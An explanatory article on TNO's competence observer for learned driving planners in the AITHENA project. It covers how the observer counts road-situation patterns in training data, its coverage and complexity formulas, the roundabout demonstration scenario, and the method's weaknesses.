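# Competence observation for automated vehicles: how a separate module judges a learned planner

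## What it means for a driving planner to be competent

A competence observer is a software module in an automated vehicle. It runs alongside the neural network that plans the vehicle's movement and estimates how reliable that network is in the current traffic situation. The Dutch research organisation TNO published the idea in 2021 for a network that predicts what other drivers will do, then applied it to planning networks in AITHENA, a European research project on trustworthy AI for road vehicles. In AITHENA, the estimate depends on how much similar driving the planner's training data contained and how difficult the current situation is.

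### The driving stack and the learned planner

The software that drives an automated vehicle forms a chain, usually called the driving stack. Arnautovic, Bassoumi and colleagues (2024), in *D5.1 Testing and evaluation methodology for AI-driven CCAM systems*, divide it into perception, understanding and decision-making. (CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility; the document is AITHENA's plan for testing its software.) Perception turns raw sensor data into a first model of the surroundings. Understanding adds information to this model, such as a map or radio messages from other vehicles. Decision-making uses the finished model to produce a trajectory, a timed sequence of future vehicle positions and speeds. The vehicle's controls then steer, brake and accelerate to follow it. Other groups divide the chain differently. TNO's *Context-aware motion planning crucial for future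 of automated driving* (2024), for example, has five steps: sense, comprehend, predict, plan and act. The software repeats this process while the vehicle moves, usually recalculating the route to the destination least often, the trajectory more often and the control commands most often.

A learned planner is a neural network that makes driving decisions in place of explicit rules written by programmers. Engineers train it on examples of driving, adjusting its parameters until its trajectories come close to those in the examples. The network in AITHENA's first design took a simplified bird's-eye view of the surroundings as input and produced a trajectory. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues, 2025) describes the final design, which replaces the picture with lists of numbers for the vehicle's own motion, nearby road users, the route, traffic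 lights and yield lines. This network also predicts how the other road users will move in the short term, and it produces weights that show how much each input counted towards the result.

Neither design includes an output for "no answer". A trained network performs a fixed calculation on whatever numbers it receives. Suppose the training examples contained no roundabout. At a roundabout, the network still receives positions and speeds in the usual format, combines them using the weights it learned on straight roads and crossings, and outputs a trajectory in the usual form. The trajectory may be good, but its form doesn't show whether it is. The TNO study that started this line of work, *A hybrid-AI approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions* (Paardekooper, Comi and colleagues, 2021), describes this as an important drawback of neural networks in safety-critical systems,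 because a network learns a mapping from input to output and cannot reason about whether it is competent to produce a reliable output.

Engineers can test a planner in open loop or in closed loop. In open-loop evaluation, they feed it recorded driving and measure how far its trajectories lie from the recorded driver's. The planner's output does not affect its next input, which also comes from the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner's trajectory moves the vehicle, in a simulator or on a road, so an early error changes all its later inputs. A planner that does well in open loop may therefore do poorly in closed loop. Aranjuelo and colleagues report that planners which learn from recordings in open loop perform poorly in closed loop, and they redesigned their network largely for this reason.

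### Experience and difficulty

Arnautovic and colleagues define competence in terms of experience. A planner is more competent in situations it has met often and in many variants than in unfamiliar ones, and its expected competence rises with the number of similar examples and how similar they are. A year and a half later, Aranjuelo and colleagues kept this idea and added difficulty. They define competence by whether the system can meet its requirements in a given context, and consider it higher where the context is familiar and simple. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out the TNO group's method, explains why difficulty matters. People and learning algorithms both need more practice for complex situations than for simple ones, so the number of examples that is enough for an empty straight road may be far too small for a crowded crossing.

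The 2024 report illustrates the definition with a vehicle approaching a roundabout. Its planner has learned mostly from North American driving, where roundabouts are rare. The planner's competence should fall as the vehicle approaches, because it is leaving a context that the training covered well for one that it barely covered. This should happen even though nothing on the vehicle has broken and the planner runs exactly as before. AITHENA turned the example into a test requirement. The engineers were to exclude roundabouts from the training data, then verify that measured competence dropped in the unfamiliar context and correlated with the planner's performance.

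A planner with low competence in a situation is less reliable there than in situations it knows better, but it does not necessarily fail. In one scene in Braat and colleagues, the competence score is low, yet the planner correctly keeps the vehicle stationary behind the vehicle ahead. A single scene is therefore poor evidence for or against a competence estimate. If the estimate is good, errors over many scenes should be larger or more frequent where competence is low. The same paper also ties competence to trust. It says that a trustworthy system need not always know what to do, but people's trust in it should match what it can do, which requires the system to identify where it is not competent.

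A planner's ability to meet its requirements in a certain context is a property of the planner, and the amount of similar training data is only incomplete evidence of it. Two planners trained on the same data have identical experience, but one may have learned well and the other badly. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a paper on training driving networks with hard scenarios, defines a network's capability more directly, as its probability of success in a given scenario. Engineers can measure that probability by running the scenario in closed-loop simulation. Doing so for every candidate scenario takes too much computing time, so the paper proposes a separate predictor that estimates the probability from the network's behaviour. Assessing competence in AITHENA's sense requires no such trial runs, but the assessment is indirect. Braat and colleagues write that their score is meant to assess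 whether correct functioning "can be guaranteed" in a context, but a count of past examples cannot establish that guarantee.

### Confidence, test scores, design limits and human skill

Many networks output a figure for their own confidence, but it comes from the same calculation as the answer and has the same gaps, so it cannot be relied on to show competence. Comi, Grappiolo and colleagues (2021), in their slides for *A Hybrid-AI Approach for Competence Assessment of Automated Driving Functions*, point out that deep networks tend to be overconfident, especially in classification. The network in that study predicted whether another road user was about to cut in ahead of the vehicle, and its training data contained no motorcycles. It still computes a prediction for a motorcycle, and a high probability would be no evidence that the training data had included any. TNO's separate reasoning module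 had information about both the dataset and the scene, and it correctly marked the prediction as unreliable.

An average test score also hides competence, because rare situations barely affect it. Braat and colleagues counted road situations in recordings from Singapore in nuPlan, a public driving dataset. Of 179,144 scenes, 287 show the vehicle on a roundabout. At one scene every half second, that is less than two and a half minutes out of roughly 25 hours. On a test set with the same mix, a planner that failed in every roundabout scene and nowhere else would still have a success rate above 99.8 per cent, so the average would not show whether it can handle roundabouts.

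Being inside the operational design domain (ODD) is different from being competent. The ODD is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, for which engineers design a driving system. If the ODD is dry urban streets with a limit of 50 km/h, a suburban roundabout lies within it, but a planner whose training data had no roundabouts is not competent there. A vehicle can also be outside the ODD on a road layout that is common in the training data. Arnautovic and colleagues list road works, weather, damaged infrastructure and accidents among the things that can put a situation outside the ODD. Heavy snow on a well-known straight road may do so without changing the number of similar road layouts in the training data, and the scene descriptions in Braat and colleagues contain lanes, crosswalks and road users but no weather. TNO's own texts do not strictly separate the ODD from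 the planner's experience. Paardekooper, Comi and colleagues write of an ODD "described by the training data set", which makes design limits and experience the same thing by definition.

TNO also uses "competent" in a different sense. Its 2025 leaflet *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* presents a method for judging whether a vehicle drives as people at a given place expect, with regard for traffic rules, fairness, comfort, politeness and short travel times. It expresses these expectations as mathematical assertions and sets the acceptable ranges to match competent human drivers. The method judges the driving itself, whereas a competence observer judges how much reason there is to expect good driving.

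In AITHENA's simulator, a redesigned planner matched its reference trajectories almost perfectly in open loop. During a left turn in closed loop, the vehicle followed the planned path stably but left the boundaries of its route. Aranjuelo and colleagues traced this to the training examples: the simulator's built-in driver, which the network had learned from, also crossed the boundaries, and the module that adjusts the planner's trajectory did not take them into account. More left turns of this kind in the training data would have given the planner more experience without improving the turn. Experience counts in favour of a planner only if the examples are good, and Aranjuelo and colleagues acknowledge that good driving is often subjective. They developed a framework for characterising recorded behaviour so that they could select good examples before training.

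### Requirements in words, networks in numbers

The requirements for an automated vehicle and its ODD are written in words. Aranjuelo and colleagues give the example of a system that has to navigate urban intersections in Germany. The planner, however, receives coordinates and speeds, and its engineers score it in metres, for instance by the average distance between the planned trajectory and the recorded one. Engineers can't look up a number in the network that stands for "intersection", and none of the usual scores is specific to Germany. The report calls the requirements symbolic and the network sub-symbolic, and it regards the gap between them as a major challenge for trustworthy AI. Good performance on test data shows that the planner does well on similar data, but it does not ensure that the planner meets a requirement stated in words.

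AITHENA had this problem with its own planner. nuPlan's recordings come mainly from the United States and Asia, so they lack specific features of European roads. A small average error on nuPlan is therefore weak evidence of how the planner will handle a German intersection, however many scenes go into the average. The project's engineers tried to fill the gap with synthetic data from a digital copy of a test centre in Aldenhoven, Germany. To notice the gap, somebody had to know where the recordings came from and what roads there look like, because the average error would not have revealed it.

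The competence observer narrows the gap by describing the training data in terms of objects and relations, such as a vehicle approaching an intersection. TNO describes the present scene in the same vocabulary. An engineer can then look up how often a situation named in a requirement occurred in the training data, and the vehicle's software can look up the same for the situation in front of it. The answer is also in a form that a person can check. The method's weakness is that people choose the vocabulary by hand, and Aranjuelo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice can favour some contexts over others. If nobody has defined a pattern for tram crossings, the observer will not lower its estimate of a planner's competence because the planner lacks experience with trams.

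### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a vehicle should monitor its own capabilities is older than learned planners. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, trace it back more than three decades. They explain that it became urgent because, from SAE Level 3 upward, the automated system must monitor its own performance, which the driver does at lower levels. At TU Braunschweig in 2015, Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues, in *Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support*, split the driving task into a hierarchy of abilities. For example, adaptive cruise control depends on selecting the right vehicle to follow, which depends on detecting the vehicles ahead. In operation, each ability becomes a skill with a current performance level, and these levels could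 replace monitoring by a human. The Braunschweig group saw a limit to the analogy with human drivers, however, because a technical system "does not gain experience in a human sense".

TNO nevertheless based its notion of competence on experience. A skill level falls when part of the system performs worse than normal, whereas TNO was concerned with a network that has no faults but meets something new. One motive TNO cites is a Dutch Safety Board report on accidents in which automated functions often could not handle the situation. Paardekooper, Visser and Pauwels (2020) sketched an approach that combined learned networks with explicit knowledge, in a joint project of TNO, the University of Amsterdam and the research institute CWI. The 2021 study then tested the approach on the cut-in predictor, with the aim of warning the driver or a safety system about two seconds ahead. AITHENA moved the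 idea from predicting other drivers to planning the vehicle's own path. Its test plan appeared in January 2024 and the report on its final algorithms in July 2025. An IEEE conference on vehicle validation also accepted the paper by Braat and colleagues in 2025. AITHENA published the final evaluation of its use cases around the turn of 2026, and the project has since ended.

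## Where the observer sits and what it receives

AITHENA has four use cases, and the competence observer belongs to Use Case 3, which covers decision-making. According to AITHENA's short description of this use case, the vehicle should explain its decisions to the people inside it and handle unforeseen circumstances in a way they can understand. The observer serves the second of these aims. It works alongside a chain of five modules that turns a destination into steering commands.

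### The five modules

*D1.2 User group needs report and technical use case definition* (Beemelmanns, Doncel and colleagues, 2024) splits vehicle guidance into three levels. Navigation finds a route, guidance turns the route into a trajectory, and stabilisation keeps the vehicle on that trajectory. Global route planning comes first, taking the vehicle's current position and a destination and outputting a route through the road network.

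The route goes to the local environment model. This module also receives map data, radio messages from other vehicles and the objects that the vehicle's sensors have detected. It merges everything into one description of the area around the vehicle, then converts it into the format each later module needs. The radio messages can add things that the vehicle's own sensors have not detected. In one of the use case's two scenarios, a vehicle hidden from view runs a red light, and the automated vehicle brakes at its own green light because it has received a message about the other vehicle.

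The learned planner, which AITHENA's documents call "CNN-based Behaviour Generation" or "Tactical Decision Making", comes next. In the 2024 design, it receives the bird's-eye view as a stack of images, each showing one kind of information, such as road users or the road itself. Beemelmanns and colleagues point out that the trajectory it outputs is coarse and may be physically impossible for the vehicle to drive.

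In the design by Arnautovic and colleagues, trajectory supervision therefore tests the planner's trajectory against a set of rules, for example on collisions and on what the vehicle can physically do. It makes small corrections where they are enough. If the planner has produced nothing satisfactory, the module can overrule it by starting an alternative action. Its output is always a trajectory that the vehicle's controllers can follow. AIthena's *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (2026) describes the project's version as an algorithm based on model predictive control, which calculates how the vehicle would move over the next seconds and searches for the best motion within set limits. The module protects only against what those limits cover, and in the simulated left turn they did not include the boundaries of the route.

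The control algorithms receive the supervised trajectory and convert it into values for the actuators that steer, accelerate and brake. AITHENA did not develop these algorithms, although a vehicle cannot drive in closed loop without them.

### The observer's two inputs

The observer receives the planner's training dataset before the drive and the current situation from the local environment model during it. TNO converts each recorded moment in the dataset into a knowledge graph, a database of typed objects and the relations between them, and counts how often each combination of road situations occurs. During the drive, the observer converts the current situation into the same kind of graph. In the version by Braat and colleagues, the graph contains the lanes, intersections and crosswalks within 50 metres, as well as the type, distance, speed and size of each road user. The observer looks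 up how often the same combination occurred in the training data, adjusts for the scene's complexity and outputs one number between 0 and 1.

In the 2024 design, the competence score goes to trajectory supervision. The planner does not receive it, so the score does not affect the trajectory the planner computes. Trajectory supervision uses the score to estimate how far it can rely on that trajectory, and starts a suitable action if the score is low. It needs the score because a trajectory can pass every check and still be wrong. For example, a path that goes the wrong way around an empty roundabout hits nobody and stays on the road. If the checks do not cover the direction of travel, a low competence score is the module's only sign that the path may be wrong.

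### How the planner changed

AITHENA's first planner was a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in an image. The redesigned planner is a transformer, which takes a list of items and calculates how much each one should influence the others. Aranjuelo and colleagues describe the new planner as an extension of PlanT, an existing transformer for driving. Each item on its list, whether a road user, a traffic light or part of the route, includes a rectangle that gives its position and size. The main addition to PlanT is explicit information about the vehicle's own current motion.

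Adding the current speed to the planner's input helps because a real vehicle never follows a trajectory exactly. If the vehicle is moving at 8 metres per second and the next trajectory starts at 10, the controllers receive a sudden demand for more speed, and such mismatches can build up from one planning cycle to the next. A planner that receives the current speed can start its trajectory at that speed. In the tests by Aranjuelo and colleagues, the new planner's trajectories started at the input speed, which they consider necessary for stable driving in closed loop. The engineers also used augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples.

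The training data for the new planner came from nuPlan and the synthetic Aldenhoven drives. In its closing lessons, AIthena is sceptical about using simulated data for this purpose, because the planner copies the simulator's driver. AIthena suggests recording instructed drivers or observing natural traffic from drones instead.

### What carries over to a new planner

The switch from images to lists does not affect the observer, because the observer does not use the planner's parameters, input format or output. It needs only descriptions of the training data and the present scene. In TNO's own experiment, Braat and colleagues applied the observer to Autobot, a planning network whose architecture differs from those of both AITHENA planners, without having to add anything to it. The drawback is that two planners with the same training data always get the same score, however differently they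 drive.

A change in the training data requires more work. Engineers have to convert the new recordings into graphs, search them for the same patterns and update the counts. They may also have to recalculate how many examples are sufficient. Braat and colleagues set this number to the average count over all combinations of patterns, which was below 1,000 in the Boston part of nuPlan and above 2,000 in the Singapore part. Raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the coverage of a combination with 500 examples from 0.5 to 0.25, although the planner has lost none of its experience. Complexity changes too, because the method scales each component of it between the lowest and highest values in the dataset. One new scene with far more traffic cones than any other can therefore lower the complexity scores of many other scenes.

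For AITHENA's planner, the graph would also have to include the synthetic drives. The observer would then count simulated and recorded intersections as equal experience, despite the project's doubts about simulated driving. Engineers would have to update the planner and the counts together, because a vehicle with a retrained planner and old counts would produce scores based on the previous planner's experience.

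### Reasons to keep the observer outside the planner

Because the observer is separate from the planner, engineers don't have to modify the planner to use it. Established methods for measuring a network's uncertainty include deep ensembles, which train several networks and compare their answers. Braat and colleagues object that these methods require changes to the network's training or execution and significantly increase the time it needs to compute an answer. The observer adds nothing to the planner's computing time, but it needs computing power of its own to build a graph and search it for patterns while the vehicle is moving. Braat and colleagues worked with stored recordings at one scene every half second, so their experiments do not establish how quickly the observer would run in a vehicle.

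People can also trace the reasons for a score. If it is low, an engineer can check whether the training data had too few similar scenes or the scene is unusually complex, then look up which situations were rare. Aranjuelo and colleagues list this breakdown as an advantage for accountability, but admit that nobody had developed an interface to show which parts of the scene affect the score most. Without one, a passenger could not work this out, though an engineer with access to the database could.

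The way networks learn is another reason to keep the observer separate from the planner. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve whatever its engineers measure. If a planner grades itself and the grade is part of that measure, it may learn to give high grades without driving any better. The observer's score is not used to train the planner, so the planner cannot learn to raise it. Engineers can still raise it, even by accident. For example, a one-minute recording of a vehicle waiting at a junction contains 120 scenes at half-second intervals. All of them raise the count, but the planner learns little from them after the first few.

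### Errors that the observer shares or misses

The observer and the planner both depend on the local environment model, so an error in that model affects both. If the sensors miss a pedestrian at a crossing, the planner computes a trajectory for an empty crossing, and the observer builds a graph without the pedestrian. The score may even rise, because in the formula by Braat and colleagues every road user adds to the complexity of the scene, and complexity lowers the score. Trajectory supervision will not detect the danger either if its collision check uses the same list of road users.

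An outdated map can have a similar effect. If it shows an ordinary intersection where the town has since built a roundabout, the observer looks up intersections, which are common in nuPlan, and returns a high score. The radio messages in Use Case 3 help with hidden vehicles, but they also pass through the environment model, so they do not give the observer an independent view.

These failures are realistic. AITHENA's closing lessons report that perception models with high benchmark scores performed significantly worse in bad weather or when sensors were misaligned. The project's perception engineers also found a partial remedy, which is to have the vehicle estimate the uncertainty of its perception while driving and pass the estimate to motion planning. The observer's graph records an object's type and distance but has no place for this estimate.

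The observer also needs the planner's training data, which Aranjuelo and colleagues list as a weakness because sharing that data may cause problems. A carmaker that buys a planner from a supplier may never see the recordings. The supplier could send only the counts and scaling values, since the observer does not need the recordings during a drive, but the carmaker would have to trust the counts without being able to check them.

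Finally, the observer's score depends only on the scene and not on the trajectory, so a good trajectory and a terrible one get the same score in the same scene. The score also does not change if a software error corrupts the planner's parameters. Such an observer can therefore supplement the checks in trajectory supervision but cannot replace them.

### The roundabout scenario

AITHENA also designed a demonstration scenario around the roundabout example. Arnautovic and colleagues call it SCEN_10 in their text, but their list of scenarios labels it SCEN_09 and uses SCEN_10 for a perception test. As the vehicle approaches a roundabout, a layout missing from the planner's training data, the observer should report lower competence to the trajectory supervision module. That module should then rely less on the planner and guide the vehicle through on an alternative trajectory. Beemelmanns and colleagues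 explain that the project deliberately left roundabouts out of the training data to suit the demonstration, which it could do because it was not developing a finished product.

The vehicle must also meet the use case's general requirements to follow its route, keep to its lane and adapt its speed to the surroundings. One indicator is the distance to the lane boundaries, which must be at least half a width, presumably the vehicle's. Another is the time gap to whatever is ahead, which must be greater than zero. This is a very low bar, because the gap reaches zero only in a collision. The requirements (REQ) and performance indicators (KPI) in the table concern the observer.

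| Label | What it demands | How AITHENA planned to check it |
|---|---|---|
| REQ_31 | The planner's training data contain no roundabouts | Report on the road layouts in the dataset |
| REQ_32 | The observer measures the planner's competence from the context | Competence is lower in contexts missing from the training data, and it correlates with the planner's performance |
| REQ_33 | The vehicle trusts the planner's trajectory less when competence is low and starts an alternative action | Compare the lane and speed indicators with and without the observer |
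| KPI_12 | The score correlates with the planner's performance | The correlation is positive |
| KPI_13 | The score responds to how often a context occurs in the training data | Less presence leads to less competence |

REQ_33 is the most useful of these, because it tests whether the vehicle drives better with the observer than without it. The two indicators are much weaker. KPI_12 sets no minimum, so a correlation of 0.01 would satisfy it. An observer that counts examples meets KPI_13 almost by definition, because having fewer examples of a context lowers the count and therefore the score, unless there were more than enough to start with. Passing KPI_13 shows that the software counts correctly but provides no evidence about the planner.

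Even if the planner failed at the roundabout, the cause might be that roundabouts are harder for it than straight roads, rather than that it lacks experience with them. Engineers could check this by training a second copy of the planner on data that includes roundabouts and comparing the two planners, but the requirements do not include this comparison.

The scenario also fits poorly with the data and patterns the project later used. Braat and colleagues count 508 nuPlan scenes in Singapore and 219 in Boston in which the vehicle enters, leaves or drives on a roundabout. Engineers would have to remove these scenes before training to meet REQ_31. The observer has patterns for entering, driving on and leaving a roundabout, but none for approaching one. Arnautovic and colleagues expected competence to fall during the approach. With these patterns, it might not fall until the vehicle reaches the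 entrance, which would leave less time to react.

The plan was to develop and demonstrate the system in simulation, then on a real vehicle on a closed test track. By July 2025 the parts existed, but Aranjuelo and colleagues report separate tests of them. They ran the new planner in closed loop with trajectory supervision. They tested the observer on recorded data with Autobot and found a weak link between the observer's score and the planner's errors. In its summary of the project's October 2025 closing event, AIthena states that Use Case 3 measures competence in real time and triggers safer strategies when needed. The published lessons from the use case cover the checks on the planner's trajectory but not the observer. Results from a joint test would belong in the project's final evaluation report, which AIthena says assesses the performance indicators.

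## How the competence score is computed

The observer's score comes from a method that Braat and colleagues published in October 2025. The score combines two numbers, coverage and complexity, which the software calculates from a graph of the scene. Coverage reflects how often the current combination of road situations occurs in the training data, and complexity reflects how demanding the scene is.

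### The scene graph

A graph consists of nodes, which stand for things, and edges, which stand for relations between two things. Braat and colleagues make one graph per scene and store it in Neo4j, an open-source graph database. The software first takes from the map the lanes, intersections and crosswalks whose centres lie within 50 metres of the vehicle, and cuts the lanes into pieces at most 10 metres long. All lanes of a road get the same number of pieces. It then adds the automated vehicle and the objects around it, placing each on the piece of lane it overlaps most.

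| Node | What the graph records about it |
|---|---|
| Lane piece | Speed limit, length |
| Connector (a path through an intersection) | Turn type, length |
| Lane marker | Type of line |
| Crosswalk | Only an identifier |
| Automated vehicle | Speed, size |
| Object | Type, distance, speed, size |

The graph has three types of edge. "Next" runs from a lane piece or connector to the one that follows it. "Connected to" joins a lane piece or connector to the lane marker beside it. "On" places a crosswalk, an object or the vehicle on a lane piece or connector. Suppose the vehicle is waiting behind a van at an intersection. Its node has an "on" edge to one lane piece. A "next" edge runs from that piece to the van's piece, and further "next" edges run from the van's piece to the connectors for turning left, going straight on and turning right.

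The software makes a new graph for every half second of driving. Braat and colleagues processed part of nuPlan, which produced 179,144 graphs for Singapore and 72,480 for Boston, or about 25 and 10 hours of driving. They put the full recordings at around 120 hours for each city.

The graph has no traffic lights, stop lines or signs, although Braat and colleagues say that engineers could add them. Without this information, approaching a red light and approaching a green one count as the same experience, even though the planner has to stop at one and drive on at the other. Much of the information is already in nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) present in *Towards learning-based planning*. Its maps include stop lines and car parks. They also inferred the state of the traffic lights from the movement of traffic, taking a light to be green if vehicles were driving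 through the intersection in the direction it controls.

The score doesn't account for weather or daylight either. Karnchanachari and colleagues excluded heavy rain and night driving from nuPlan to protect the quality of their automatic labels, so a planner trained only on nuPlan was trained on no examples of either. Yet the observer would return the same score on a rainy night as on a dry afternoon with the same roads and traffic.

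### Nine patterns

The software searches each graph for nine patterns, which Braat and colleagues call sub-scenes. They describe these as the minimal set that seemed relevant, given what the graph contains. The table shows how many scenes contain each pattern, alone or with others.

| Sub-scene | Singapore | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a straight road | 116,838 | 50,826 |
| Crossing an intersection | 114,956 | 44,614 |
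| Approaching an intersection | 108,818 | 47,256 |
| Another vehicle behind | 32,714 | 32,568 |
| Another vehicle ahead | 19,539 | 24,571 |
| Approaching a pedestrian crossing | 5,149 | 11,173 |
| Driving on a roundabout | 287 | 50 |
| Entering a roundabout | 130 | 104 |
| Leaving a roundabout | 91 | 65 |

The AITHENA report by Aranjuelo and colleagues lists only eight patterns and omits the one for the vehicle behind. Both texts report identical results for the score, so they probably describe the same software, and the shorter list is probably an oversight.

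Engineers write each search as a query in Cypher, Neo4j's query language. The query for a straight road finds a lane node with an edge to another lane node and marks both. A second query checks whether the vehicle is on one of the marked nodes. Engineers can chain several queries for more complicated patterns, such as a four-way intersection.

The pattern names are more precise than the queries behind them. The straight-road query, as Braat and colleagues print it, has no condition on the shape of the road, so it would also match two lane pieces in a bend. The patterns also overlap more than their names suggest. In Singapore, the counts for straight roads and intersections add up to 231,794, far more than the total number of scenes. If each pattern counts once per scene, at least 58,000 scenes must match both patterns.

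None of the nine patterns involves a pedestrian or a cyclist. The pattern for a pedestrian crossing depends on the crosswalk, not on whether anyone is using it. If engineers removed every scene with a cyclist from the training data, the observer would give the retrained planner almost the same coverage as before, because the only change would be slightly smaller totals. In TNO's 2021 study, the reasoning module flagged a motorcycle because the training data contained none, which an observer with these nine patterns could not do.

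The graph also contains distinctions that the patterns leave out. Connectors record the turn type, but the patterns count left turns, right turns and driving straight on all as crossing an intersection. A double-parked van, which Karnchanachari and colleagues mention as typical of Boston, would at most count as a vehicle ahead.

The patterns also don't record which side of the road traffic uses. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner called UrbanDriver only on recordings from Las Vegas, then tested it in all four of nuPlan's cities. Its open-loop score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely its trajectories matched those of human drivers, was 0.91 in Las Vegas, 0.57 in Boston and 0.28 in Singapore. They attribute the low score in Singapore to its left-hand traffic. The observer would still count intersections in Las Vegas as experience for intersections in Singapore. Braat and colleagues'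 own trial has the same problem in reverse, because they took the training data from Singapore and the test scenes from Boston.

### Why combinations count

Braat and colleagues count scenes by the exact set of patterns each one contains, which they call a composite sub-scene. They count a scene with a straight road and a vehicle ahead separately from one that also has a vehicle behind. A count for "vehicle ahead" alone would mix different tasks, such as following a vehicle along a straight road and following one around a roundabout.

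Nine patterns allow 511 non-empty combinations, but most never occur. Singapore averages more than 2,000 scenes per combination, which implies fewer than 90 different combinations there. Boston averages fewer than 1,000 scenes per combination, which implies more than 70.

The published method counts only exact matches, so a training scene that differs from the current one in a single pattern contributes nothing. Suppose the training data contains 200 scenes of the vehicle alone on a roundabout and none with another vehicle behind it there. When a car pulls up behind, the count drops from 200 to zero, although the planner's task has hardly changed. AITHENA's original definition of competence was less strict, because it considered how similar the earlier examples were as well as how many there were.

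### Coverage

The count becomes a number between 0 and 1 through the coverage formula:

Coverage = min(n, c) / n

Here c is the number of training scenes with exactly the same combination of patterns as the current scene, and n is the number that engineers consider sufficient. The term min(n, c) is the smaller of the two. Coverage reaches 1 when c equals n, and further examples do not raise it.

Braat and colleagues adapted this formula from another TNO paper, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024). The original formula measures whether a database of recorded scenarios, from which engineers derive tests for automated vehicles, covers the ODD. A scenario in this sense develops over time. A cut-in, for example, lasts from when the other vehicle starts to change lanes until it is ahead. The formula pairs each category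 of scenario with each of a set of tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside on the left". It takes the smaller of n and the number of recorded scenarios for each pair, adds up these values and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the metric on more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways, with ten categories and 18 tags. Coverage was complete with n = 10 but incomplete with n = 100, because some pairs were rare. The recordings contained only 17 merges into an occupied lane with a vehicle alongside on the left, so that pair counts in full when n is 10 but for only 17% of its full value when n is 100. The result therefore depends heavily on n. They suggest setting n to at least 1, or higher for better statistics, and leave the question of how much coverage is enough to future work.

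They also warn that high coverage can hide gaps. If the only categories are "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", every moment of a recording belongs to a category, yet the database may miss something important about what another vehicle did. The warning also applies to Braat and colleagues' patterns, although these are more specific. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish between a vehicle ahead that is cruising, accelerating or braking, while the observer classes all three as a vehicle ahead.

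The formula also needs a different n for a planner. In a test database, n is the number of scenarios that engineers want available, but for a planner it should be the number of examples after which the network drives well. Braat and colleagues did not measure that number. They set n to the average count because this keeps the results comparable and spreads them widely between 0 and 1. An engineer could measure a better value by training the same planner with 100, 500 and 2,000 scenes of one kind and finding where its errors stop falling.

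Using the average also makes coverage independent of the total amount of data. If engineers increased the training data from 25 to 50 hours of driving with the same mix of situations, every count would double, but so would the average, and every coverage value would stay the same. Coverage shows how rare a combination is compared with others in the same dataset, so it captures only part of the planner's experience.

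### Half a second is not an encounter

A waiting vehicle keeps adding scenes to the count, so the same count can represent different amounts of experience. An n of 2,000 scenes is about 17 minutes of driving. If the vehicle crosses each intersection in 10 seconds, those scenes come from 100 crossings. If it also waits for a minute each time and the pattern stays the same, they come from about 14 crossings. The observer would report full coverage in both cases.

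De Gelder and colleagues' metric largely avoids this problem because it counts events. Each of their 2,992 cut-ins is a separate manoeuvre, however long it took. The problem arose when Braat and colleagues applied the formula to snapshots. Snapshots inflate the counts for slow traffic in particular, because a vehicle that takes twice as long to pass through the same place produces twice as many scenes. A simple correction would be to count an unbroken run of scenes with the same combination as one encounter, though engineers would then have to choose a much smaller n.

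### Complexity

The complexity score is the average of three parts:

Complexity = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

Here c₁ stands for the variety of things in the scene, c₂ for obstacles on the road and c₃ for moving traffic. (These have nothing to do with the count c in the coverage formula.) The software first computes a raw value for each part and then scales it:

scaled value = (raw value − lowest in dataset) / (highest in dataset − lowest in dataset)

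The raw value for variety is the number of different kinds of things in the graph, such as lanes, crosswalks, pedestrians and traffic cones, so thirty pedestrians add no more than one. The raw value for obstacles is the total number of traffic cones, barriers and unclassified objects.

The three parts come from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Quantification of Driving Scenarios with Dynamic Evolution Characteristics*, who wanted to find demanding scenarios for testing automated vehicles. Their first part covers weather, light and time of day, and their second covers obstacles and how slippery the road is. The graph contains no weather, light or road surface, so Braat and colleagues replaced the first part with the variety count and reduced the second to obstacles. They also dropped occlusion, the degree to which something hides a road user from view, so a pedestrian half hidden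 behind a parked van adds no more complexity than one in plain sight.

Liu and colleagues give any scene with three or more obstacles the maximum obstacle value. Braat and colleagues instead scale the number of obstacles by the highest number in the dataset. If the most cluttered scene has 20 obstacles and the emptiest has none, a scene with three gets a value of 0.15. Adding a more cluttered recording to the dataset would lower that value.

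This scaling can also fail during a drive, when the vehicle meets something more extreme than anything in the dataset. Suppose the highest obstacle count in the dataset is 20 and the vehicle arrives at roadworks with 80 obstacles. The scaled value is then 4, so complexity is at least 1.33 and the competence score is negative if coverage is above zero. The published formulas don't limit values to the range from 0 to 1. Engineers could easily add such a limit, and would have to before using the score in a vehicle.

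### The moving-traffic formula

The third part of complexity should reflect how much attention a human driver would have to pay to other road users. Its raw value is:

v × the sum, over all other road users, of (0.5e^(−|x|) + 0.5e^(−|z|)) × ln(1 + e^t)

The symbol v is the speed of the automated vehicle. For each road user, x is the distance along the road, z is the distance across it, and t is a constant for the type of road user. The term e^(−|x|) equals 1 when x is zero and shrinks quickly as the distance grows. In Liu and colleagues' list, t is 0.7 for a pedestrian, 0.8 for a cyclist or other rider, 0.9 for a car and 1 for a large vehicle. The factor with t makes little difference, since pedestrians count least and a large vehicle at the same position counts only about 19 per cent more.

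The distance terms cause a more serious problem. Because the formula adds them, a road user needs to be close in only one direction to get a high weight. A car 50 metres ahead in the middle of the same lane has zero distance across the road, so that term alone contributes 0.5. A car 5 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side gets 0.5e^(−5) from each term, or about 0.007 in total. If the distances are in metres, the distant car counts about 74 times as much as the near one.

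Liu and colleagues use the same distance function, so Braat and colleagues did not introduce this by mistake when they adapted the formula. Neither paper gives a unit for x and z. The order of the two cars would reverse if one unit were longer than about 7 metres, for instance if the software measured distance in tens of metres. Even then, every vehicle in the same lane would keep a weight of at least 0.5 at any distance.

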